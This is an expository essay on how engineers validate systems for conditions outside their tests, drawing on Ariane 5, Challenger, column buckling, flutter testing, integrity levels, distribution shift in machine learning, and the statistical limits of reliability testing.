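# Validating engineered and machine-learning systems for conditions outside their tests

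## What validation shows and for which conditions

Engineers validate a system by checking whether it does what people need in real use. They cannot test a complex system in every condition it will meet, so they test it in some, calculate its behaviour in others and infer the rest. Their inferences are only as good as the match between the conditions of use and the conditions they tested or analysed. Aircraft makers, carmakers and their regulators have long experience of judging this match. Developers of machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than explicit design decisions, face the same problem.

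The loss of a European rocket in 1996 shows how equipment with a good record can fail when the conditions change around it.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 flew normally for about 37 seconds, then veered off its path, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement and sends the data to the main computer. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design, particularly the software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

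One routine in that software aligned the measuring platform before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane models, this let the launch team restart the countdown after a late hold without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would share their software.

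The routine computed a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit, causing a conversion error. Each unit was specified to report a failure and shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit, running the same code on the same motion, did so about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not happened.

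The developers had looked for errors of this kind. They could not protect every conversion because the processor's workload was capped at 80%, so they worked out which ones could overflow. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. For the other three, including horizontal bias, they reasoned that physics limited the value or that the safety margin was large. This reasoning held for horizontal bias on Ariane 4, because that rocket's path over the first 40 seconds cannot make the variable large enough to overflow. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the reasoning.

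Two kinds of test could have exposed the fault. The first was running the inertial unit through the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. The supplier rigorously tested the unit under environmental stresses beyond those Ariane 5 would impose, but never ran this test. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's specification, so the test was not required. Engineers could have done it by feeding simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The second kind of test was simulation of the complete flight, but the project used software models in place of the two inertial units. It had planned to include the real electronics but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it regarded the units as fully qualified. When investigators later ran the unit's software with the trajectory from the actual flight, the failure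 reappeared step by step. In its summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency described the tests as "not sufficiently representative" and promised to simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a commentary on the accident, refers to Henry Petroski's history of bridge-building, in which collapses often came when engineers extended a design rather than when they built its first, cautious version.

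### Specification, use and the inputs in between

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that a system, or a model of it, does what its real use requires. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses the words in nearly this way for aircraft systems. Under it, developers validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The Ariane failure was a failure of validation. The unit could satisfy its specification and still cause the loss of the rocket, since the specification required the shutdown and omitted the trajectory.

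A system's input distribution is the set of inputs and conditions it meets, together with how often each occurs. Testers describe it with an operational profile, which lists the classes of use and the probability of each, and they draw their tests from this profile. A profile for a car's brakes might put 70% of stops on dry road, 25% on wet road and 5% on ice. Tests in those proportions give a fair estimate of how often the brakes will fail for a driver who meets that mixture. The estimate could be badly wrong for a driver in a colder country who meets ice on half of all stops, even though the tests covered all three kinds of road.

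Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are those that the training or test distribution does not contain or hardly ever produces. Whether an input is OOD depends on what it is compared with. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is supposed to work. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but so few training images show it that the model may never have learned it. The rare sign is the more awkward case because the driver has kept to the stated conditions and has no reason to expect trouble. Flight 501 was similar in that the rocket flew the trajectory it was built to fly, which was OOD only relative to the evidence about one of its parts.

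### How a distribution can shift

Any difference between the distribution on which developers trained or tested a system and the one it meets in use is a distribution shift. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the right answer to it. The joint distribution then splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

Hodge and colleagues define three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the answer that goes with a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. In label shift, the frequency of outcomes, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, p(x | y), stays the same. In concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer.

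A spam filter can undergo all three. Suppose that it learned from one woman's mail, in which one message in ten was spam.

She takes a job in Lisbon and begins to receive mail in Portuguese. She would still judge any given message as she would have before the move, but the filter has processed almost no messages like these. This change is called covariate shift, and it makes the filter's accuracy on the new messages uncertain.

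Now suppose instead that her mail provider starts to block most spam before it arrives, and the share of spam in the remaining mail drops from 10% to 1%. The spam that still gets through looks the same as before, and so does the genuine mail. This is label shift. Say the filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 2% of genuine messages. Both rates stay the same after the change, because the filter is the same and each rate concerns only one class of mail. But out of every 1,000 messages, the junk folder used to receive 90 pieces of spam and 18 genuine messages, so one item in six was there by mistake. After the change it receives 9 pieces of spam and about 20 genuine messages, so more than two thirds of its contents are mistakes.

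Concept shift occurs if an email user grows tired of a shop's newsletter that she used to enjoy. The same newsletter still arrives at the same rate, but the right answer is now "junk".

The distinction matters because each kind of shift is detected differently. New kinds of input can be seen as soon as they arrive, before anyone has judged them. A pure concept shift does not change the inputs, so only new judgements from the user can reveal it. Real changes often combine the kinds. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, heavier rain than the designers anticipated, and the import to the UK of a car designed for US roads among the causes of covariate shift. They also describe label shift as the arrival of a class that was missing from the training data, which can be treated as the extreme case in which a class's frequency rises from zero. Nothing in Ariane 5 had learned from data, but its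 case is closest to covariate shift because the velocities changed while the correct reading for a given motion stayed the same.

### Calculation and testing

Engineers rely on a complex design mainly because they can calculate how it will behave or because they have tested it on the distribution of conditions it will face. Whether these are the only grounds is disputed. In practice engineers use both, and airframe rules show how the two can be combined.

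US rules require makers of large aircraft to prove the strength of the structure by test, unless structural analysis has proved reliable. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) acknowledges that proof by test alone is impractical in most cases, so that calculation supplies a large part of the evidence. But the calculation has to earn its place. For complex modern structures the FAA treats methods such as finite element modelling, which divides a structure into many small pieces and computes the forces in each, as reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them. How much new testing a design needs then depends on its distance from what engineers have tested already:

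- If the structure is nearly identical to a tested one, the earlier tests may be enough. An example is a heavier version of an aircraft with thicker parts and the same geometry.
- If the structure is similar but the changes reach into the model, as a different spacing of the wing ribs can, some additional testing may be necessary.
- If the materials or the design concept differ significantly, the maker normally tests large components or a nearly complete airframe.

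Other aviation rules follow the same logic. For helicopters, *§ 29.307 Proof of structure* in the US federal code (eCFR) allows structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS 25.301 Loads* requires flight measurements to validate the methods used to calculate loads, unless the maker shows that those methods are reliable.

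Each ground depends on different assumptions about the future. Calculation depends on the relations in the model still holding in the new conditions, and on the range of input conditions including those that will occur. If the result is acceptable across that whole range, there is no need to know how often each condition will arise, which makes calculation attractive for conditions that nobody can stage.

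Testing can validate a system without a theory of why it works, but it requires a stronger assumption about the conditions. If the result is a failure rate, future conditions must be the same as those in the tests and occur in about the same proportions. If the tests target the worst cases instead, those cases must bound everything the system will encounter. The FAA therefore wants a manufacturer that relies on tests alone to choose loads that encompass all the critical design loads. The tested item must also represent the items in service. For a metal part that is the only path for a flight load, the manufacturer can satisfy this condition by multiplying the test loads by 1.15 to allow for variation in the material.

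A good service record is a kind of test, and the same condition applies to it. The FAA lets an applicant cite comparable experience on other aircraft if the applicant can show that the experience is valid for the new installation.

On Flight 501, the developers relied on a calculation about the unprotected variables that was sound for Ariane 4, and on test evidence in the form of the unit's clean record, which also came from Ariane 4. Having both kinds of evidence added little protection because they shared an unexamined premise about the trajectory. Lions therefore recommended that the programme include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive.

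### Integrity levels

The amount of evidence needed depends on the consequences of a failure. Safety standards use integrity levels, which set how rigorous the assurance must be and often correspond to a tolerable failure rate. The most widely applicable scheme, in IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 has automotive levels A to D, with D the strictest. Aviation also uses letters, but A is the strictest.

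The table gives approximate rates for the three schemes, based on *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) and, for aviation, also on FAA material.

| Scheme and unit | Strictest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, failures per flight hour | A: 10⁻⁹ | B: 10⁻⁷ | C: 10⁻⁵ | D: 10⁻³ |
| Road vehicles, failures per hour | D: 10⁻⁸ | C and B: 10⁻⁷ | A: 10⁻⁶ | none |
| IEC 61508, failures per use | SIL 4: 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3: 10⁻³ | SIL 2: 10⁻² | SIL 1: 10⁻¹ |

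The figures in the last row apply to functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and are not directly comparable with hourly rates. IEC 61508 has a separate hourly scale for functions in continuous demand.

The strictest aviation figure, one failure in a billion flight hours, applies to catastrophic failure conditions, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a target of less than one accident in ten million hours from all systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allotted a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. The FAA treats the figures as guidelines. Meeting them is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however improbable.

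Assigning a level already involves a judgement about the conditions of use. In the automotive scheme, as Lohn describes it, engineers grade each hazard by the severity of the injuries, by how easily a driver could control the situation, and by exposure, which is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the hazard matters. For the most severe injuries and the least controllable situations, the level rises from A through B and C to D as exposure goes from very low to high. If a company sells the same car in a country where the dangerous situation is more common, the level its engineers worked to may be too low.

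The FAA notes that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because there are too many tests. Validation therefore has to rely heavily on how the system is developed. The FAA's alternative to exhaustive testing is development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

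The numbers in the table need particular care when applied to software, and two of the standards Lohn quotes assign no probability to software faults. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, says that one cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error as one can for random hardware failures. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data.

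Flight 501 makes the reluctance easy to understand. Bearings wear out at unpredictable times, and two seldom fail in the same second, so a spare helps. A fault in deterministic software produces an error whenever the triggering input arrives, so a spare running the same software fails too. The failure rate is the rate at which the conditions of use produce that input. For the overflow in the inertial unit, that rate was effectively zero on Ariane 4, but the failure was certain on Ariane 5's normal trajectory, so no single failure rate for the software could have been right for both rockets.

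## Predicting behaviour in untested conditions by calculation

Engineers could have found the overflow on Flight 501 before launch by calculating the horizontal bias from the planned trajectory. Before engineers trust a model in untested conditions, they compare its predictions with experiments and decide how far beyond those experiments to rely on it.

The validation domain is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared predictions with measurements. The application domain is the range in which they will rely on the predictions. It is usually larger, and the hardest part of the work is extending predictions to conditions that no experiment has covered.

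### Checking the numerical solution

Most models of flow, heat or stress consist of differential equations that have no exact solution for a practical shape. A computer solves them approximately by dividing space into small cells and time into short steps. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) lists five main sources of numerical error: cells that are too large, time steps that are too long, iterations that stop too early, rounding, and programming mistakes. Engineers look for these errors before they compare the model with experiments, because errors can cancel out and make a poor model agree with the data.

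Engineers estimate the error due to cell size by solving the same problem on finer and finer grids. Suppose a model calculates a pipe wall's temperature as 104°C on a coarse grid and 101°C after the engineers halve the cell size. With a common type of method, halving the cell size cuts the error to a quarter. The change of 3 degrees is three quarters of the coarse grid's error, so that error was 4 degrees and the finer grid's result is still about 1 degree too high.

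In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) turn estimates of numerical error into bands around the result and add up the bands for cell size, iteration and rounding. They caution that the estimate for cell size works only once the grid is fine enough for the error to shrink at its regular rate, and that such a grid is extremely difficult to achieve in complex problems.

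### Comparing prediction with measurement

For fluid flow and heat transfer, engineers can follow ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. They choose one quantity at one set of conditions, such as the rate at which a finned tube transfers heat, and subtract the measured value D from the simulated value S:

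E = S − D

This comparison error, E, combines the error in the model's equations with three others: numerical error, error from wrong input values, and measurement error. The engineers want to isolate the model's own error. They estimate a standard uncertainty for each of the other three and, if these are independent, combine them into the validation uncertainty:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

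If the errors follow a bell curve, the model error lies within E ± 2u_val with 95% probability. For example, suppose the simulation gives 105 watts and the experiment gives 100, with uncertainties of 1 watt for the numerical solution, 2 for the inputs and 2 for the measurement. Then the difference, E, is 5 watts, the combined uncertainty, u_val, is 3, and the model error is between −1 and 11 watts. The model might be perfect or 11 watts too high, and only a better experiment or better-known inputs could show which. Because a large u_val widens this range, a small E is then only weak evidence that the model is accurate.

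Not everyone accepts the squared numerical term. Roy and Oberkampf argue that numerical errors resemble a steady bias rather than random scatter, so that adding their variances has no foundation. They also prefer to compare whole distributions. If the inputs vary from one unit to the next, the simulation and the experiment each produce a spread of results. Let F(x) be the share of results at or below a value x. Their measure of disagreement is the area between the two curves:

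d = ∫ |F_sim(x) − F_exp(x)| dx

If the measured deflections of a beam have the same spread as the predicted ones but are all 2 mm larger, d is 2 mm. This measure needs as much care as E, because if engineers know the inputs so poorly that the model predicts only a wide range, any measurement inside that range gives a d of zero.

A complete system is often too large or too dangerous for such experiments. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend comparing the model with data at several levels, from simple problems that isolate one piece of physics up through subsystems. How much each comparison shows about higher levels depends on the physics. They consider the inference strong for smooth flow of a simple fluid and weak for turbulent flames or fracture.

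### From the validation domain to the application domain

Oberkampf and colleagues treat a validation result as a historical statement that a model achieved a certain accuracy on certain problems. Any claim about a new case is an inference, and they know of no general way to measure how close a new case is to the validated ones when the physics is complex.

Roy and Oberkampf describe how to estimate the model's error where no data exist. Engineers calculate d at every tested condition and fit a regression of d against a variable such as speed. They extend the fit to the new speed to get an estimate, d̂, and calculate a prediction interval of half-width w around it. The allowance for error in the model's equations is max(d̂, 0) + w. If d̂ is 4 mm and w is 1.5 mm, the allowance is 5.5 mm.

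Roy and Oberkampf then combine this allowance with the uncertainty in the inputs, keeping random variation separate from ignorance. The lengths of mass-produced parts vary at random, so a probability distribution can describe them. A fixed quantity that nobody has measured has a single true value, so they give it a range without assigning probabilities to the values in it. They run the model over the random variation repeatedly, each time with different values from the ranges, and keep the outer limits of the results. If a beam must bend by less than 5 mm with 95% probability, the designer accepts the design only if the lowest probability within those limits is at least 95%.

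The regression is the weak point because it assumes that the error will keep changing in the new conditions as it did in the old ones. *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain*, a guide from NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, warns that error in the model's form quickly becomes the main unknown as inputs move further from the tested range, because simplifications that worked in the tests may stop holding. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, include among the factors to consider how far the model extrapolates and how much it relies on empirical data. A conservation law should hold in the new conditions, but a coefficient that engineers fitted to test data may not. If they tuned the coefficient until the model matched the tests, the match no longer measures the model's error.

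NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) deals with extrapolation by requiring a label. It is the current edition, 7009B, of a standard whose development drew on the investigation of the shuttle Columbia's loss in 2003. In projects that adopt it, analysts must either keep a model within its permitted uses and the domains in which they have verified and validated it, or attach a warning to the results. The warning has to give the type of limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences for the result. The standard also grades the validation evidence:

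| Level | What the predictions agree with | Conditions compared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Measurements on the real system in its operating environment | The whole domain of operation |
| 3 | Measurements on the real system in a representative environment | A significant part of the domain |
| 2 | Measurements on a representative system | Some points within the domain |
| 1 | No measurements, but the concept is sound | None |
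| 0 | Insufficient evidence | None |

For levels 2 to 4, analysts can use a more detailed model instead of the measurements if that model meets the same level. NASA sets no minimum level, but it requires analysts to tell decision makers which level they reached and how far it falls short of the project's threshold.

### A rod that buckles

An extrapolation can fail badly even when all the test data are good. Suppose an engineer compresses a steel rod 2 m long and 20 mm in diameter, pinned at both ends so that the ends can turn. The rod shortens by 0.032 mm at 1 kN (roughly the weight of a 100 kg person), 0.064 mm at 2 kN and 0.095 mm at 3 kN. The points lie on a straight line, as elastic theory predicts.

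To find where the line ends, she looks up the steel's yield strength, which is 250 MPa. The rod has a cross-section of 314 mm², so she calculates a limit of about 79 kN. Her heaviest test load was only 4% of that.

In fact the rod will give way sideways at about 3.9 kN. Leonhard Euler worked out the reason in the eighteenth century. Suppose the rod bows slightly, so that a point on it moves sideways by a small distance y. The load P now acts off-centre and bends the rod further, while the rod's stiffness resists. The two effects balance when

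Y·I·y″ + P·y = 0

Here Y is the stiffness of the steel (Young's modulus, about 200 GPa), y″ is the curvature of the rod, and I depends on its thickness. For a round rod of diameter d, I is πd⁴/64, which comes to 7,854 mm⁴ in this case. With both ends pinned in place, the rod can hold a bowed shape only once the load reaches

P_crit = π²·Y·I / L²

For a length L of 2 m, the buckling load is 3.9 kN. The rod springs back from a nudge under a smaller load, but under a larger one the slightest bow grows until the rod collapses.

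Euler's formula does not include the strength of the steel, so a stronger grade would raise the 79 kN yield load but not the buckling load. The buckling load depends strongly on length. A rod half as long would buckle at 15.5 kN, and the formulas predict that one shorter than about 44 cm would yield before it buckled. A crushing test on a short piece of the same rod would therefore have seemed to confirm the engineer's mistaken prediction.

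Extrapolating the model's error would not have helped either. Her straight-line model has almost no error at 1, 2 or 3 kN, so a regression on those errors would predict almost none at 10 kN.

If the rod is perfectly straight, the tests give no sign that it will fail. Real rods have a slight bow, though, and in Euler's theory the load multiplies it by 1/(1 − P/P_crit). If the middle starts 0.5 mm out of line, the bow grows to 0.67 mm at 1 kN, 1.03 mm at 2 kN and 2.2 mm at 3 kN. This adds less than 0.01 mm to the shortening, which she could easily take for measurement scatter. But if she divides the original bow by the bow at each load, she gets 0.74, 0.48 and 0.23. These points also lie on a straight line, which reaches zero at 3.9 kN. She could therefore have predicted the collapse from tests at safe loads if she had known to measure the bow.

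### Safety factors and margins

Engineers allow for uncertainty by requiring more capacity than they calculate a design needs. Before accepting the design, they multiply the expected load, or divide the calculated capacity, by a factor of safety. The factor of 1.15 that the FAA applies to test loads on some metal parts works the same way.

A safety factor of 2 on the rod's buckling load would limit the applied load to 1.9 kN, which leaves room for a slightly thin rod or a slightly high load. The same factor on the strength of the steel would permit 39 kN, ten times the load at which the rod buckles. Safety factors allow for quantitative errors in a failure that someone has calculated, but protect against a failure nobody thought of only by luck. NASA advises analysts to record which uncertainties they intend a factor to cover, so that later users do not rely on it for others.

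A fixed factor also does not reflect how uncertain a particular calculation is. The US nuclear weapons laboratories use a ratio that does. The country stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and in 2001 the laboratories began to develop a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). By 2006, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the agency in charge of the weapons had endorsed QMU as its principal method of assessing and certifying them without tests. The directors of the three laboratories must report in writing to the Secretary of Energy every year on whether the stockpile is safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume.

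The margin, M, is the difference between the expected value of some quantity and the threshold at which the device stops working. U is the combined uncertainty in the value and the threshold. If M/U is well above 1, the device should work even if the estimates are wrong by as much as the engineers think possible. Suppose the rod's buckling load could be anywhere within 0.4 kN of 3.9 kN because its thickness and stiffness are uncertain. At a load of 3 kN, the margin is 0.9 kN and M/U is a little over 2. At 3.6 kN, M/U falls below 1, although the rod will probably still hold.

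In a 2009 review, the National Academies called QMU a "sound and valuable framework" and wanted the laboratories to use it more. They also found that the laboratories needed better ways to identify uncertainties, combine them and carry them through a calculation. The laboratories had not identified all the margins or all the performance gates, which are the ranges that key quantities must stay within for the weapon to work. The method also relied on expert judgement. A senior manager at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, told the National Academies that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal rather than a reality.

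The missing gates seem to be the most serious of these problems, because the ratio cannot reveal them. Suppose the engineer knew only about yielding and put the limit at 79 ± 8 kN. At a load of 30 kN, she would calculate an M/U of about 6 even though the rod had already collapsed.

### Widening a flight envelope

Test pilots, unlike the weapons laboratories, can approach a dangerous condition gradually. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which it may fly. One of the main dangers near the edge of the envelope is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow. If something disturbs a wing at low speed, the vibration soon dies away. The rate at which it does so, called damping, can fall as the aircraft flies faster. If damping drops below zero, the vibration grows and may break the wing.

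Tech Briefs describes how NASA put its Aerostructures Test Wing, a small experimental wing, through the usual sequence of tests. Engineers first loaded and shook the wing on the ground and found natural frequencies of 14.05 Hz in bending and 22.38 Hz in twisting. They used the data to build computer models that predicted when flutter would begin. In flight, they made the wing vibrate at a series of test points with rising speed and air pressure, and analysed its response at each one. In test programmes like this, engineers compare the response with the prediction before they clear the pilot for the next point. If the damping is lower than predicted, they stay at that speed until they understand why.

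This makes each extrapolation short, and engineers can learn from damping much what they could have learned about the rod from its growing bow. But damping does not always fall steadily. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques*, an early account of such tests, reports one case in which engineers predicted flutter by extrapolating the decay of vibrations at lower speeds, and another in which they could make no valid extrapolation. It also records flutter at a speed lower than one already flown, so a successful flight did not guarantee that the same speed would be safe the next time.

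Tech Briefs calls damping trends unreliable and describes a NASA tool, the flutterometer, that combines flight data with a mathematical model of the aircraft. At each test point it predicts where flutter will begin, which helps engineers decide how far the next step can go. Methods that use only flight data tend to be poor at low speed and improve only as the aircraft nears flutter. The flutterometer's predictions are cautious from the start, but they remain too cautious even when the real limit is close. According to Mobility Engineering's *Flight Test System for Accurately Predicting Flutter* (2016), engineers have traditionally set the edge of the envelope with a 15% margin where the damping trend suggests that flutter may be near.

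A team that understands the physics well enough can deliberately exceed the limit. Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) report that NASA's X-56A flew beyond its flutter speed while its control system suppressed the vibration.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the managers of the space shuttle programme launched Challenger in conditions well outside their experience. Its booster rockets consisted of segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. Hot gas leaked through a joint in the right booster, and the shuttle broke up soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

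The air temperature at Challenger's launch was 36°F (2°C). The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that this was 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier launch (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The O-rings had been damaged or had let gas or soot past them in four of the 21 earlier launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, and in every earlier launch below 61°F.

Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, saw the danger, and the company first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the Presidential Commission that NASA considered the temperature data inconclusive, because one of the worst leaks had happened at about the highest launch temperature, and asked Thiokol to reassess. McDonald agreed that the data were inconclusive but said they pointed in the wrong direction and that the launch was "far from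 our experience base". Thiokol's management then reversed its advice, although its engineers remained opposed. The Commission found that those who made the final decision did not know about the written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition.

The argument about the warm launch depended on which flights people looked at. The Commission's report plots temperature for the flights with O-ring trouble and then for all flights. Among the troubled flights alone, damage occurs in both warm and cool weather, so temperature seems to matter little. Adding the trouble-free flights suggests that temperature does matter, because all of them took place at 61°F or above. The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that the complete data would probably have led to a different decision. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by a safety consultancy, replies that it is unclear how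 much of the data anyone had compiled by then.

Even the complete data stopped 15 degrees above the launch temperature of 36°F. Cold rubber stiffens and springs back into a gap more slowly, so there was a physical reason to expect worse sealing, but nobody had a validated model of how the joint would behave at 36°F. If the data really were inconclusive, the managers had no basis for predicting that the seals would hold. Under NASA's current standard, a model prediction for 36°F based on launches down to 51°F would need a warning label. The standard also recommends that analysts report dissenting technical opinions to the decision makers.

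### What calculation requires

Engineers can rely on calculation outside the tested range only if they know the physics that will apply there. The rod's designer knows that Euler's equation holds at 4 kN as well as at 3 kN. The shuttle managers lacked this knowledge for a cold joint. The designers of NASA's Parker Solar Probe depended on such knowledge because they could not send a trial spacecraft to the Sun first.

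They also need to measure the quantities in the equations, including some that are easy to overlook. Euler's formula for the rod assumes that the ends can turn freely. If clamps stop them from turning, the buckling load is four times higher, at 15.5 kN. Real joints fall between these two cases, so an engineer who knows the steel and the dimensions exactly could still be wrong by a large factor if she guesses how firmly the joints hold.

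Finally, engineers need a warning when the regime changes, meaning that a different mechanism begins to control what happens. A theory of the new mechanism can provide this in advance, as Euler's does for buckling. Without such a theory, engineers need to monitor a quantity, such as damping, that changes measurably while the system is still safe. Some researchers are also trying to calculate the behaviour of neural networks in advance. This is harder because developers can read every parameter exactly but have few general laws for predicting how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

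## Statistical testing on the expected inputs

When engineers cannot calculate how a system will behave, they can test it on a random sample of the inputs they expect and estimate how often it will fail. But showing that failures are extremely rare takes more testing than anyone can do.

### Drawing tests from an operational profile

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, promoted the operational profile as a guide to testing. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described a procedure for determining how people will use a system and dividing the development effort in the same proportions. Musa (1999) gives part of a profile for telephone software, in which answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%. A tester with time for 1,000 tests would pick operations at random with these probabilities,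 and so would run about 180, 170 and 150 tests of these three types. If a deadline cut the testing short, the functions people use most would still have had the most tests.

Some failures depend on the order of events as well as their frequency. For such cases, the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a usage model, which lists the states of use and the probability of each move between them. For a cash machine, the model might give a 95% chance that a customer enters the right PIN after inserting a card and a 5% chance of a wrong one. Each random walk through the model is one test.

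### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs in its profile. If testers draw n inputs independently, the chance that the system passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, they need enough tests that a system with rate p would pass them all at most 5% of the time. Writing α for that 5%, they need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, or n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α) / p

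The approximation holds when p is small. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is ln 20, or about 3, so testers need about 3/p tests without a failure. To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 such tests at 95% confidence and about 4,600 at 99%.

The same formula works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, testers must run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

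These figures assume that the system passes every trial. If it fails once, the testers need about 4.7/p trials to support the same claim, and if it fails twice, they need about 6.3/p. If they fix the fault instead, they have a new program, and the old tests count towards it only if the repair introduced no new faults.

### Why the strictest targets are out of reach

Aviation's strictest integrity level, for catastrophic failure conditions, has a target of one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method could show that software meets targets of this kind. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years.

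They also examined three possible shortcuts, one of which is to run the tests faster than real time. This would work for a system that handles one input a day if each test took a tenth of a second, because the testing would then take about 16 months. But flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

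Another shortcut is to extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. To meet the target, the program would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

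The remaining shortcut is to have three teams write separate versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers would then only need to show that each version fails on no more than one input in a million. But the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so every team tends to get them wrong.

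Testing cannot justify the assumption of independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through the beliefs of an observer. They asked how long a program is likely to keep working after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Suppose that it fails at some constant rate λ and that the observer initially considers every rate equally plausible. The failure-free run makes high rates less plausible, in proportion to e^(−λt₀). Averaging over all the rates gives the probability that the program will survive for a further t hours:

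P = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The observer can be 95% sure only that it will survive the next 53 hours. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours.

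An observer who knows more beforehand could be more optimistic, but would need good reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million more. The test adds so little evidence that the observer must already believe this before it starts. A company's good record gives only modest support. If its development method has succeeded on all ten of its projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed on the next one is 11/12. Programmers also cannot add a safety factor as the designer of a steel rod can, because software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress.

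Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if software were this reliable, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. They suggest, among other things, designing the surroundings so that no program has to be so reliable. Under UK guidelines for nuclear power at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check a failure rate that low with about 30,000 tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest level, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

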